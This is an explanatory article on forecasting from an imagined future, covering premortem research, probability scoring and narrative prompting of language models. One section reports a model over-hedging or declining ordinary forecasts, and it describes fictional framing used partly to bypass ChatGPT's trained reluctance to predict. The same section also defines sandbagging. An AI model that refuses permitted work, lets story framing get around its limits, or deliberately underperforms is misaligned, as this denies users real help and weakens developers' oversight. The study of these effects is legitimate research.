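# Does narrating from the future improve forecasts by humans and language models?

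## What it means to forecast from an imagined future

Forecasting from an imagined future means imagining that a coming event is already over, then reporting or explaining what "happened". Psychologists were testing the technique by the 1980s, and project managers use a version of it to look for weak points in their plans. Since 2023 researchers have also tried it on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by having them write speeches, scenes and conversations set in the future. Several of these people say that the change of standpoint improves forecasts. Whether it does depends on the forecaster's task and on what counts as an improvement.

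Take a team that is about to start a year of work on a piece of software. Someone who is worried about delays could put the matter to the team, or to a language model, in any of these ways:

- "Will the project be late?"
- "Suppose the project is late. Why?"
- "It is next December. Write the report on how the project went."

Answering "Will the project be late?" requires a prediction, either yes or no or, more usefully, a probability such as 60%. "Suppose the project is late" fixes the outcome, so the team only has to find causes for it. An engineer who puts the chance of delay at 5% can answer as fully as a colleague who thinks delay is certain, and their answers need not show who holds which view. The writer of the December report, however, has to decide whether the project finished on time, so the report contains a forecast even though nobody explicitly asked for one.

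A vivid and sensible explanation for an imagined delay can describe something that will almost certainly not happen. Such explanations concern P(cause | late), the probability that a given cause was at work if the project is late. A forecast of delay concerns P(late), the probability that the project will be late at all. Suppose a supplier's bankruptcy accounts for half of all the delays the team can picture, so that P(cause | late) is 0.5. If the probability of delay is only 5%, the probability of a delay caused by a bankrupt supplier is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%.

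### Prospective hindsight and future narratives

Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and explaining why it did. The person only supposes the outcome, rather than knowing it as in ordinary hindsight, and has no more information than before. According to the Gulf Times column *Hindsight its not just for past events*, the academic Karl Weick believes the technique works because people find it easier to imagine detailed causes for one outcome than for several.

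A premortem is a planning exercise built on this idea. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2007) describes how managers can run one. Before work begins, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone in the room spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure on their own, and then they read them out in turn. Afterwards, the project manager uses the list to look for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein points out that people in an ordinary critique discuss what might go wrong, whereas in a premortem they discuss what did. He adds that team members often keep their doubts to themselves during planning, and that a premortem makes it safe to voice them. A longer list of reasons after a premortem could therefore mean that people imagined the failure more vividly, or just that they said what they already thought.

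Studies of language models usually compare two kinds of prompt. A direct prompt asks the model for a prediction or a probability. A future narrative prompt asks it for a text set after the event, in which the outcome appears as fact. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, the economists Pham and Cunningham (2024) used both. One of their direct prompts asked for US inflation and unemployment month by month. The matching narrative prompt asked ChatGPT to write a speech in which Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, looks back from October 2022 and recites the past year's figures. Another asked for a scene in which a family watches the 2022 Oscars. The prompts didn't include the figures or the winners, so ChatGPT had to supply them. Pham and Cunningham chose a speaker who would know the facts in order to force the model to give a definite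 answer, and they made the forecast secondary to telling a good story.

Some prompts set in the future fix the outcome in advance. "Write the news story on how the project came to finish six months late" specifies the delay, as a premortem does, so the resulting story can't show whether the model would have predicted it. The economist Janna Lu left the outcome open in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). Lu had language models write a short film script in which two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, talk on the day after an event was due. The instructions allowed for the event not having happened and required the characters to quote the probability that their own models had given it.

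Lu's script yields a stated probability, the number a model gives for how likely an event is, but most stories don't include one. A single December report describes the project as either late or not late, so a researcher who wants a probability has to run the same prompt many times and count the outcomes. If 70 of 100 reports describe a delay, the sampled frequency is 70%. Pham and Cunningham collected their answers this way, with two research assistants each submitting every prompt 50 times.

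The frequency of an outcome across sampled stories may not match the probability the model states. A model that answers "60%" when asked directly for the chance of a late finish might still write a late finish in 95 stories out of 100, because it could choose the likelier ending in nearly every story. Treating that frequency as a 95% forecast would then greatly overstate the model's confidence.

### More reasons, better reasons, more accurate probabilities

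People who recommend these techniques claim several benefits, often without distinguishing them. One is that people think of more reasons for an outcome when they look back on it from an imagined future. To test this, an experimenter can randomly assign people to answer either "Why might the project be late?" or "The project was late; why?" and count the distinct reasons each group gives. The test doesn't require knowing how the project turned out.

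It is harder to show that people give better reasons than that they give more, because somebody has to judge the reasons. In *The premortem*, the economist Jason Collins notes that the only research Klein's article cites, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, counted reasons without assessing their quality. Klein presented it as evidence that people "correctly identify" reasons for future outcomes. Collins also describes a 2016 study in which Gallop and Bischoff had a panel of senior faculty score each team's list of risks for creativity and plausibility, and check which risks matched those that had caught planners out in the real project behind the exercise. Only the check against the real project comes close to testing whether a reason was right, and a risk that did not materialise in that project may still have been worth raising.

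Longer or better lists of reasons do not guarantee more accurate probabilities. To measure accuracy, a researcher has to collect probabilities from forecasters who don't know the outcomes, then compare them with what happened over many events. Extra reasons for a delay may be trivial, or may even make the forecast worse. Someone who has just thought of twelve ways to be late might raise a sound estimate of 30% to 60%, which is too high. Premortems are also harder to score because their users mean to change what happens. If a team hears that its supplier is unreliable, finds another and delivers on time, the warning was useful, but it would be marked wrong if scored as a prediction.

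### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average of (f − o)² over all the questions, where f is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the forecaster was certain of the wrong answer every time.

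Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the software project will be late and a 30% chance that it will go over budget. The project finishes late but within budget. The delay forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the budget forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who answers 50% to both questions scores 0.25 on each, whatever happens, so a forecaster has to average below 0.25 to show any skill. Someone who says both events are certain scores 0 on the delay and 1 on the budget, for an average of 0.5, which is worse than answering 50% to both.

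Squaring the error also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control q(1 − q), which comes from chance, but can minimize the rest by setting p equal to q. If the true probability is 60%, saying 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while saying 90% gives 0.33. A story with a definite ending, read as a forecast of 100%, would have an expected score of 0.40 even if it had the more likely ending.

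Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, and calibration is only part of accuracy. Suppose five of ten projects end late. A forecaster who gives every project a 50% chance of ending late is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but doesn't help a manager decide which project needs more staff. A second forecaster gives 90% to the five that end late and 10% to the other five. Strictly speaking, this forecaster is badly calibrated, because the "90%" events happened every time, but the Brier score is 0.01 and the manager can tell which projects need more staff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that calibration as a measure can penalise useful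 forecasting, as it does here.

Lu cautions that Brier scores from different sets of questions are only roughly comparable, since some questions are harder than others. A fair comparison of a future narrative prompt with a direct prompt uses the same model, questions and background information for both.

### Testing a language model on events that are already over

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. At this stage, the model can continue a news report or a play, but it does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, which turns it into an assistant that responds to requests and declines some of them. Its knowledge of the world comes mostly from the text used in the first stage. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer,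 the training data contain little or nothing.

The cutoff lets researchers test a model's forecasts without waiting for events to happen. Ideally they would ask the model open questions, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the answers can take months or years to arrive, and by then developers have usually moved on to newer models. Most researchers therefore use retrospective forecasting, which *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) defines as testing a forecaster on questions whose outcomes are already known. Pham and Cunningham did this in spring 2023. ChatGPT's training data stopped at September 2021, so they could ask it about 2022 and check the answers the same day.

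Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, add that a resolved question from a prediction market, where traders bet on events, also comes with a human forecast for comparison, namely the market price at the time. But they stress that such a test rewards memory as readily as foresight. Any current model can name Argentina as the winner of the 2022 World Cup without predicting anything. Leakage is any route by which information about an outcome reaches a forecaster who is not supposed to have it. Relying on the published cutoff does little to prevent it. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers may be out of date, not for use in forecasting experiments. According to Paleka and colleagues, it may also cover only the first stage of training, so that ratings collected later let in a little news. *OracleProto* (2026) likewise treats published cutoffs as a working basis for tests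 and not as a guarantee. Some researchers have used questions from before the cutoff and told the model to ignore what it knows about events after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) calls this simulated ignorance, as opposed to the true ignorance of a model that never saw the outcome.

If a model does better on resolved questions with a future narrative prompt than with a direct prompt, there are three possible explanations. The first is foresight, meaning that composing the story helps the model combine what it learned before the cutoff into a sounder judgement of what was coming. The second is leakage, meaning that the training data contained some trace of the outcome, and a story set after the event draws it out more easily than a question does. The third is that developers trained the assistant to avoid predictions, and this training may not carry over to fiction.

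Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT reluctant to predict because the company's rules restrict such things as tailored financial advice, though they allowed that narration itself might also help. A reluctant model may refuse to forecast, or answer so cautiously that it names several winners at once. Reluctance differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, and from inability, in which it has no better forecast to give.

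## Laboratory experiments on explaining an event as if it had happened

Psychologists can rule out leakage by asking people about invented events, which have no outcome anyone could have seen. In the 1970s they began comparing what people wrote about such events when they were set in the future and when they were set in the past. Later experiments also varied how certain the event was, and certainty mattered more than whether the event was set in the past or the future.

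### Putting an imaginary event in the past

In 1973 the psychologist Janet Bavelas asked two groups of students to write a professor's itinerary for a six-week sabbatical trip in Europe. She told one group that the professor "will take" the trip and the other that the professor "took" it. Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, report that the "took" group wrote significantly more detailed itineraries, while the other group wrote shorter, more fanciful and less sensible ones.

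The students knew nothing about the trip, so they made up the extra detail. More detail makes an itinerary less likely to match a real one. Suppose the professor has a 50% chance of starting in Paris and, in that case, a 40% chance of going to Rome next. Then the itinerary "Paris first" has a 50% chance of being right, while "Paris, then Rome" has a 20% chance.

Bavelas's rewording also changed two things at once. "Took" puts the trip in the past and settles that it happened, whereas a professor who "will take" a trip could still cancel it. Either change could have produced the longer itineraries. In a 1984 study by Sevón, participants explaining economic conditions in Sweden also described past events in more detail than possible future ones, but this may have been because they remembered the past events.

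The same year, Boland gave executives at a large film lending library fictional accounting reports, asked them to imagine that five years had passed, and had them explain how they had brought about the results. One executive turned against activities he had wanted to fund, saying that "looking back, I had a strong emotional reaction". But the reports spelled out the financial consequences, so he may have reacted to the figures rather than to imagining himself in the future.

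In *The effect of temporal setting on likelihood estimates* (1976), Baruch Fischhoff examined whether people think an event more or less likely when it lies in the past, which can't be inferred from how much detail a description contains. Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, cite a 2008 study by Hanko and Gilovich in which people thought that both winning and losing a coin toss were more likely in the future than in the past. Those judgements can't all be right, because the probabilities of winning and losing must add up to 100% whenever the toss takes place.

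### Separating certainty from time

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington pulled the two changes apart in *Back to the future* (1989), the study that Klein cites for the premortem. They varied whether an event was in the past or the future, and also whether it was certain or uncertain. For the late software project, the four combinations would look something like this:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
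| Future | "The project will be late next year. Why?" | "The project might be late next year. Why might that happen?" |
| Past | "The project was late last year. Why?" | "The project may have been late last year. Why might that have happened?" |

If looking back helps, people's explanations should be fuller in the bottom row than in the top, and if certainty helps, they should be fuller in the left column than in the right.

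In the first of two experiments, Mitchell and her colleagues found that certainty strongly influenced people's explanations, while the date had little influence. When people took an event as certain, they wrote longer explanations, used the past tense more, and gave a higher proportion of "episodic" reasons, which refer to particular happenings. For the software project, "the lead engineer resigned in March" would be an episodic reason, and "large projects are hard to coordinate" would not.

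In the second experiment, certainty seemed to change the type of explanation people chose rather than how long they spent explaining. This suggests that longer explanations were not just a result of spending more time on them.

The name "prospective hindsight" therefore overstates the role of looking back. These results suggest that a manager who says "this project will be late; tell me why" would get much the same response as one who asks the team to look back from next December. A premortem leader both announces a failure and places it in the past, and the announcement probably accounts for most of the effect.

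The experiment is less encouraging for someone who writes the December report without knowing how the project ended, because that writer has a later date but no certain outcome. The writer might pick an ending and treat it as settled, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not test this, since they gave participants the event to explain.

Karl Weick's explanation of why the technique works fits the finding about certainty quite well. Rollier and Turner quote him as saying that a person who treats an event as finished can picture at least one way it came about and is reminded of similar past experiences. Someone told for certain that the project will be late can do this too, without pretending that it is already next December, whereas someone told only that it might be late also has to consider it finishing on time.

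### Later experiments

No published experiment appears to have repeated the 1989 design. Rollier and Turner ran the closest later test, with 64 people who averaged 20 years of business experience. About two thirds worked for a large information-processing company, and the rest were business school academics who advised it. Each played the vice president for strategic planning at two small companies, a software firm and a maker of disk drives, in two sessions of about an hour.

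In one session, participants read three scenarios of the industry's future and wrote down the strategies they would adopt. In the other, they read scenarios in the past tense, imagined that six years had passed, and reconstructed the strategies that had made the company successful. Half of the participants did the backward-looking session first. On average, participants wrote 15.0 planning statements when looking back, 11% more than the 13.5 they wrote when looking forward. The difference was statistically significant but well short of the 30% that people usually quote for prospective hindsight.

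Rollier and Turner, like Bavelas, changed the date and the certainty of the outcome together, because only the planners who looked back had a success to explain. The design therefore can't show which change produced the gain.

They did go further than Bavelas in judging quality. Two retired corporate planners scored every plan on 18 questions about qualities such as creativity and realism, without being told which session it came from. None of the 18 scores differed significantly between the sessions. The judges then gave each statement up to ten points. The backward-looking plans earned more points in total but no more per statement, and contained no more statements that a company could carry out.

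Rollier and Turner write in their abstract that plans from the backward-looking sessions "were rated higher overall", but this is true only of the total score. If every statement gets six points, a plan with 15 statements scores 90 and a plan with 13.5 scores 81, although the ideas are equally good. In their discussion, they write more carefully that there is "little indication" that thinking backwards improved the quality of the ideas.

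Rollier and Turner found a more promising result when they divided the participants by how they had written. Half had written at least nine statements in the past tense when looking back, which the researchers took as a sign that these participants were really imagining themselves in the future. The judges' average total for this half, out of a possible 90, was 59.8 when participants looked forward and 63.2 when they looked back. For the other half, it fell from 56.4 to 54.5.

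This result is weak evidence. Rollier and Turner had not designed the experiment to compare such groups, and those who wrote in the past tense got better marks across the two sessions combined, so they may simply have been better planners. The judges could also see the tense, and may have given better marks to wording such as "We hired twenty programmers" because it sounds more definite than "hire more programmers". The two judges did not agree closely with each other either, as the correlation between their ratings was only 0.35, where 1 would mean that they ranked the plans identically.

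Participants also answered 12 questions about the sessions. They did not find the past-tense scenarios more realistic or more likely to occur, even though planners produced more ideas when using the past tense.

Other psychologists have timed or measured people's descriptions of past and future events without asking for reasons. In *Episodic Elaboration*, Anderson, Peters and Dewhurst report five experiments that recorded how fast people listed the details of an event. The results give little support to the idea that past events are easier to describe in detail. In three experiments, people listed details of past and future events equally fast, and in another they were faster for future events. In the remaining experiment, they were faster for likely future events than for unlikely ones, but likelihood made no such difference for past events. Anderson and her colleagues concluded that people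 find it easier to elaborate a future event when it is relevant to their current goals.

Darby (2019) compared events that people believed in with events that they found plausible but did not believe in. People wrote longer statements about the events they believed in, both for the near future and for the recent past. This resembles the certainty effect reported in 1989, but people may also be more familiar with events they believe in, which could explain the extra length.

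The date does affect some of what people write. Kane and colleagues asked 56 undergraduates to imagine meeting three homeless people, either in the past year or in the coming one. Students who imagined future meetings rated the three people as more alike (4.38 on a seven-point scale, against 3.64 for past meetings) and as closer to the "average" homeless person. Seventy-three people who described ordering pizza showed the same pattern. The researchers think people rely on a standard script when they imagine the future, while the details of real events limit what they imagine about the past.

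Those particulars probably came from the undergraduates' memories of people they had met. A team that pretends its project has failed has no such memories. Kane's results may explain why forward-looking descriptions are often bland, but they don't show that pretending to look back will make them less bland.

The date may also change which causes people name. Experiments by Burns, Caruso and Bartels suggest that people see future behaviour as more intentional than past behaviour. In one, 472 people imagined a game in which a stranger chose one of three dice, and the roll decided how much money each player received. The experimenters varied whether this happened in the past or the future, and whether it turned out well or badly. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), participants imagined succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and the results suggested that time affects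 how stable a cause people give. Lack of ability is a stable cause of failing an exam, while bad luck is an unstable one. Such a shift might make a list of reasons more or less useful, depending on what causes the outcome.

### How the 30% claim changed

The best-known figure in this field, from the 1989 study, measures how many reasons people give for an event. According to Collins, people who imagined that the event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might occur.

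Klein changed both parts of the finding in 2007, when he wrote that people who imagine that the event is already over become 30% better at naming the correct reasons for it. Mitchell and her colleagues had only counted the reasons, but Klein's readers would naturally conclude that they had checked them against what happened, and that the benefit comes from placing the event in the past.

Later writers have attributed Klein's wording to the original research. A blog post by the software vendor Alfred credits Mitchell, Russo and Pennington with finding a 30% gain in the ability to "correctly identify failure reasons". The post restores the contrast between an event that has occurred and one that might, but keeps the word "correctly". It also presents a result about explaining events as one about predicting failures, which is what people who run premortems care about.

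To test Klein's version, an experimenter would need events with known causes and would have to count how many of those causes each person named. Suppose one group gives ten reasons on average, four of them correct, and another gives thirteen, also with four correct. The second group has given 30% more reasons but identified no more causes, and 31% of its reasons are correct, compared with 40% of the first group's.

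### Why a longer list need not improve a forecast

Suppose an experimenter tells an engineer that a software project will certainly be late, and the engineer lists thirteen reasons why. If the experimenter had said it would certainly finish on time, the engineer might have listed thirteen reasons for that too. The number of reasons depends on the instruction, so it isn't evidence about whether the project will be late.

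Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. The odds of delay after seeing the list equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(list | late) / P(list | on time),

where the top line is the chance of getting such a list if the project is really going to be late, and the bottom line is the chance if it is going to be on time. If the engineer would write thirteen reasons in either case, the ratio is 1. Someone who put the chance of delay at 30% before reading the list should still put it at 30% afterwards.

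The list could still be informative if it reminds the forecaster of an overlooked fact. But a reason that explains a delay well can be a poor predictor of delays. For example, suppose a company has finished 100 projects, 30 of them late. The client changed the requirements in 27 of the late projects, so those changes look like an excellent explanation. But the client also changed the requirements in 56 of the 70 projects that finished on time. Of the 83 projects with changed requirements, 27 (33%) were late. A forecaster who learns that the client has changed the requirements should therefore raise the estimated chance of delay only from 30% to 33%.

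Suppose a supplier went bankrupt during four of the 100 projects, and three of those four were late. Bankruptcy explains only a tenth of the delays, so it might come near the bottom of the list. But a forecaster who learns that the supplier has gone bankrupt should raise the estimate from 30% to 75%.

The specific events that people describe when an outcome is certain may not be what a forecaster needs either. In their review of earlier research, Kane and colleagues note that people who predict when they will finish a task tend to ignore how long similar tasks have taken them. Their predictions improve when someone explicitly asks them to consider how long those tasks took and how the new one resembles them. A forecaster can learn much more from knowing that eight of the last ten projects were late than from a specific but invented detail, such as the lead engineer resigning in March.

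Sanna and Schwarz (2004) argue that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily reasons for it come to mind, so a longer list may not seem like stronger evidence. A student can easily think of three ways to fail an exam, which makes failure seem likely, but one who struggles to think of twelve may decide that failure isn't very likely. On this view, thinking of twelve ways to fail has the same effect as thinking of three ways to succeed. A manager who insists on twelve reasons for an imagined delay could therefore leave the team more confident of finishing on time.

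## Experiments on how imagining an outcome changes its judged probability

People who imagine or explain an outcome usually come to think it more likely, even when they know it was made up. Psychologists have found this in judgements about elections, sports results and people's own futures. Most of their experiments measured only how far the judgements moved, not whether they became more accurate. A few compared people's answers with the correct ones and found more benefit in thinking of reasons why one might be wrong.

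### Imagining a single outcome

Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz first demonstrated this effect in 1977. Their participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a certain event, such as suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have happened later in a patient's life. Explaining the event made them judge it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, call this the explanation bias. In a 1983 experiment by Craig Anderson, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour were still more confident in it a week later.

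Imagining an outcome can make people judge it more likely, even if they don't explain it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but their predictions of its wins and losses showed no such effect. Some students in each experiment also had to explain what they had imagined, which made no difference to their predictions.

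Carter won the election, so the students Carroll had told to imagine a Carter victory made the better forecast. If Ford had won, the other students would have done better, so the result doesn't show that imagining an outcome improves forecasts.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine events in their own lives, such as winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterward, they believed more strongly that these events could happen to them. Imagining also influenced whether people later complied with a request. Other psychologists have used the same effect to keep clients from quitting psychotherapy early. When imagining an event makes it more likely, a higher forecast may be partly right. That can happen with a person's own exam or diet, but not with the result of an election.

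People can imagine an outcome without imagining reasons for it. A student, for example, can picture Carter giving a victory speech without thinking about why people voted for him. Levi and Pryor (1987), in *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events*, therefore compared the effects of imagining outcomes with those of imagining reasons. The distinction matters for these techniques because a premortem leader asks for reasons, while a scene of a family watching the Oscars can name the winners without giving any.

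### How a story raises an estimate

The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Suppose an engineer imagines that a software project finished late because a supplier went bankrupt, and builds the story from the supplier's missed deliveries and worried emails. When a manager then asks for the chance of a delay, the engineer easily recalls these facts, which fit a delay well. With a satisfactory story already in mind, the engineer sees little need to search for facts that fit an on-time finish, such as a second supplier who could step in, and so gives a higher estimate.

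None of this depends on how likely a delay really is. A story about finishing on time would have brought the second supplier to mind instead.

In 1991 the psychologist Koehler offered a slightly different account. When people explain an outcome, they temporarily assume that it is true. They then consider how well the evidence fits that outcome, but not how well it would fit an alternative. In terms of Bayes' rule, they consider P(evidence | late) and leave out P(evidence | on time).

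Hirt and Markman found that explaining a possible relationship can change how strong people judge it to be, even when the evidence favours no side. They gave 307 students information about two firefighters, one successful and one not, including each man's four answers on a test of attitudes to risk. Both men gave two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the answers showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters. They later estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success, on a scale from −1 to 1, at 0.65 on average. The average was −0.17 among students who had explained why risk-takers might make worse firefighters, and 0.32 among students who had explained nothing. All three groups were about equally confident.

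A second experiment tested memory in 548 students, who read about two invented high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Some then imagined that the teams had already played and explained the result. The students later listed the facts they could recall. Of the recalled facts that favoured either team, 71% favoured Medway among students who had explained a convincing Medway win, compared with 53% among those who had explained a convincing Norwood win and 62% among those who had explained nothing. Their predictions for the real game shifted in the same directions, though students who knew a lot about football shifted less.

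How easily people can imagine an outcome also affects how likely they think it is. In 1985 Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds found that imagining a disease raised people's estimates of their chance of catching it when the disease was easy to picture, and lowered them when it was hard to picture. This agrees with Sanna and Schwarz's view that struggling to think of reasons for an outcome makes it seem less likely. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes a similar effect among mock jurors who read about a murder case with a DNA match. The jurors took the defendant's claim of coincidence more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

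### The conjunction fallacy

Stories also contain details, and each one makes a forecast less likely to come true, as with the professor's itinerary. A forecaster who predicts that one country will invade another and that a third will then break off relations needs both things to happen. The probability is

P(invasion and break) = P(invasion) × P(break | invasion).

The probability that an invasion happens and a break follows can never be higher than P(break), the probability of a break for any reason, because a break after an invasion is only one kind of break. People who judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone commit the conjunction fallacy.

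In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that this complete suspension would occur, both in 1983. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The estimate for both events was more than three times the estimate for the suspension alone, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one.

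To see why that can't be right, suppose an invasion had a 1% chance and a break would follow 30% of the time. The Polish story would then have a probability of 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. If there were also a 0.1% chance of a break without an invasion, the total chance of a break would be 0.4%. Whatever the numbers, that total would be at least as high as the probability of the Polish story.

Tversky and Kahneman think that people start from P(break | invasion), which is easier to judge. A break in relations would be a natural response to an invasion, so this probability is fairly high, and people do not reduce it enough to allow for the small chance of an invasion. Another of their experiments supports this. They described a man picked at random from a health survey and asked 115 undergraduates whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was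 over 55. Fifty-eight percent chose the second. When the heart attack and the age described two different men, only 29% of a new group made the equivalent mistake. The mistake was much more common when one detail helped to explain the other, as details in a good story do.

The Istanbul result can be read more charitably, since each forecaster saw only one version and nobody gave two contradictory estimates. Those who read only about the suspension may not have thought of Poland. If so, their estimate of 0.14% was too low, and the scenario helped the other group by bringing Poland to mind. A question about oil fits this reading. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in US oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. The gap was smaller than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest this is because a fall in consumption already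 makes people think of higher prices. The two groups' estimates can't both have been right, but the experiment does not show which was closer to the truth.

Someone who sees the shorter and more detailed versions side by side may notice the conjunction fallacy. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the fallacy, argues that spotting it in a direct comparison is not a general cure. A reader of a long, detailed history of the future normally has no shorter version to compare it with.

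Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they warn that scenarios bias probability estimates towards a plan's success. Suppose a project has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of going well. The story of success is easy to believe because every step in it is likely, whereas any particular story of failure begins with an event that has only a 5% chance of happening. Yet the chance that at least one step goes wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A manager who writes one failure story and finds it far-fetched could easily overlook this risk.

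### Hindsight bias

People also overestimate how likely an event was before it happened. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) define this bias as believing that an event is more predictable after it becomes known than it was before. Fischhoff first demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about a battle between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who did not know the result judged the possible outcomes about equally likely. Fischhoff told others the result and asked them to judge the outcomes as if they did not know it, but they still gave that result a higher probability.

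Fischhoff and Beyth found that people also misremember their own forecasts. They had participants estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow, and later asked them, without warning, to recall those estimates. For events they believed had happened, participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had.

The causes of hindsight bias could apply equally to imagined events. Roese and Vohs attribute the bias partly to people recalling information that fits the outcome and using the outcome to make sense of what they know. They also think people may take the ease of understanding an outcome as a sign that it was likely all along. A team that has just explained its imagined failure has recalled and interpreted information in much the same way.

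Learning an outcome, however, provides evidence that imagining it does not. Someone who learns how a battle ended may be right to revise their general view of the two armies. If a team only supposes that its project has failed, and the failure then seems to have been obvious from the start, that feeling comes entirely from the team's own explanation.

### Reasons why one might be wrong

The best evidence that listing reasons can improve accuracy comes from questions about facts. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. For one set of ten questions, the volunteers only chose an answer and stated the probability that it was correct. For another set, they first filled in a grid with every reason they could find for and against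 both answers, and rated the strength of each.

The results for the 68 people who completed the task properly were:

| | Without reasons | With reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Without the grid, participants' Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. With it, their overconfidence fell from about nine percentage points to three. Most of the gain came from better judging how likely their answers were to be right, since the increase in correct answers was small enough to be due to chance.

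A second experiment, with 200 people, tested the two kinds of reason separately. After choosing an answer, some participants wrote the best reason for it, some wrote the best reason against it, and some wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect, but writing a contrary one significantly improved calibration. The average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of correct answers fell from 0.015 to 0.009. Koriat and colleagues concluded that people already think of supporting reasons without prompting, so asking for one adds little. Participants also found it hard to argue against their own answers, and eleven of the 66 asked for contrary reasons wrote only or mostly supporting ones.

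In the group that wrote one reason for and one against, the gap fell by the same amount, from 0.012 to 0.006, but this change was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that writing only a reason against works better than writing one of each. Writing a single reason also had a much smaller effect than completing the full grid.

These questions had settled answers, and predicting one's own future may be different. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Accuracy in Predicting Personal Events* (1985), Stephen Hoch found that business students were too optimistic about how they would do on the job market. Reasons against the result they expected affected their confidence more than reasons for it. Hirt and Markman list the study among those in which considering the opposite reduced overconfidence. In work published in 1984, Hoch had people write reasons why a future event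 might happen and why it might not, and the side they thought about first influenced their judgement more.

Listing reasons a forecast might be wrong does not always improve real forecasts. In a study of 481 American lawyers with cases due to go to trial, some wrote down why they might not achieve the minimum goal they had set for their case. Doing so did not improve their calibration, and the lawyers as a whole were overconfident.

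### One story or several

If a single story misleads because people stop looking for others, a second story with a different ending might correct the error. Hirt and Markman tested this in the summer of 1993 with 115 baseball fans, who first read about the seven teams in the National League East. Most of the fans were then asked to imagine that the season was over and the Montreal Expos had finished first, and to write down what might explain this. This task is very close to prospective hindsight. Some of them then did the same for a second team. Finally, all the fans estimated the probability that the Expos would finish first.

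| Winner or winners explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

One story about the Expos winning raised fans' estimate of the team's chances by 23 percentage points. A second story about another believable winner removed most or all of that rise. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well, made almost no difference. Fans who struggled to explain a Marlins victory may even have taken the difficulty as a sign that the Expos had no serious rivals.

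The Philadelphia Phillies won the division. That alone is weak evidence against the 69% estimate, since likely outcomes sometimes don't happen. The fans' own rankings are stronger evidence. Fans who had explained nothing ranked the Phillies and the Expos about equally, ahead of the other five teams. If they were right that the two teams were equally likely to win, neither could have had more than a 50% chance.

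The second story did more than offset the first. Fans who explained a win for the Cardinals or the Cubs then ranked the Phillies higher, but not the team they had just explained. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, and most of these fans had not written about them. Apparently the second story reminded people that the race was open, and they then thought of the strongest rival themselves.

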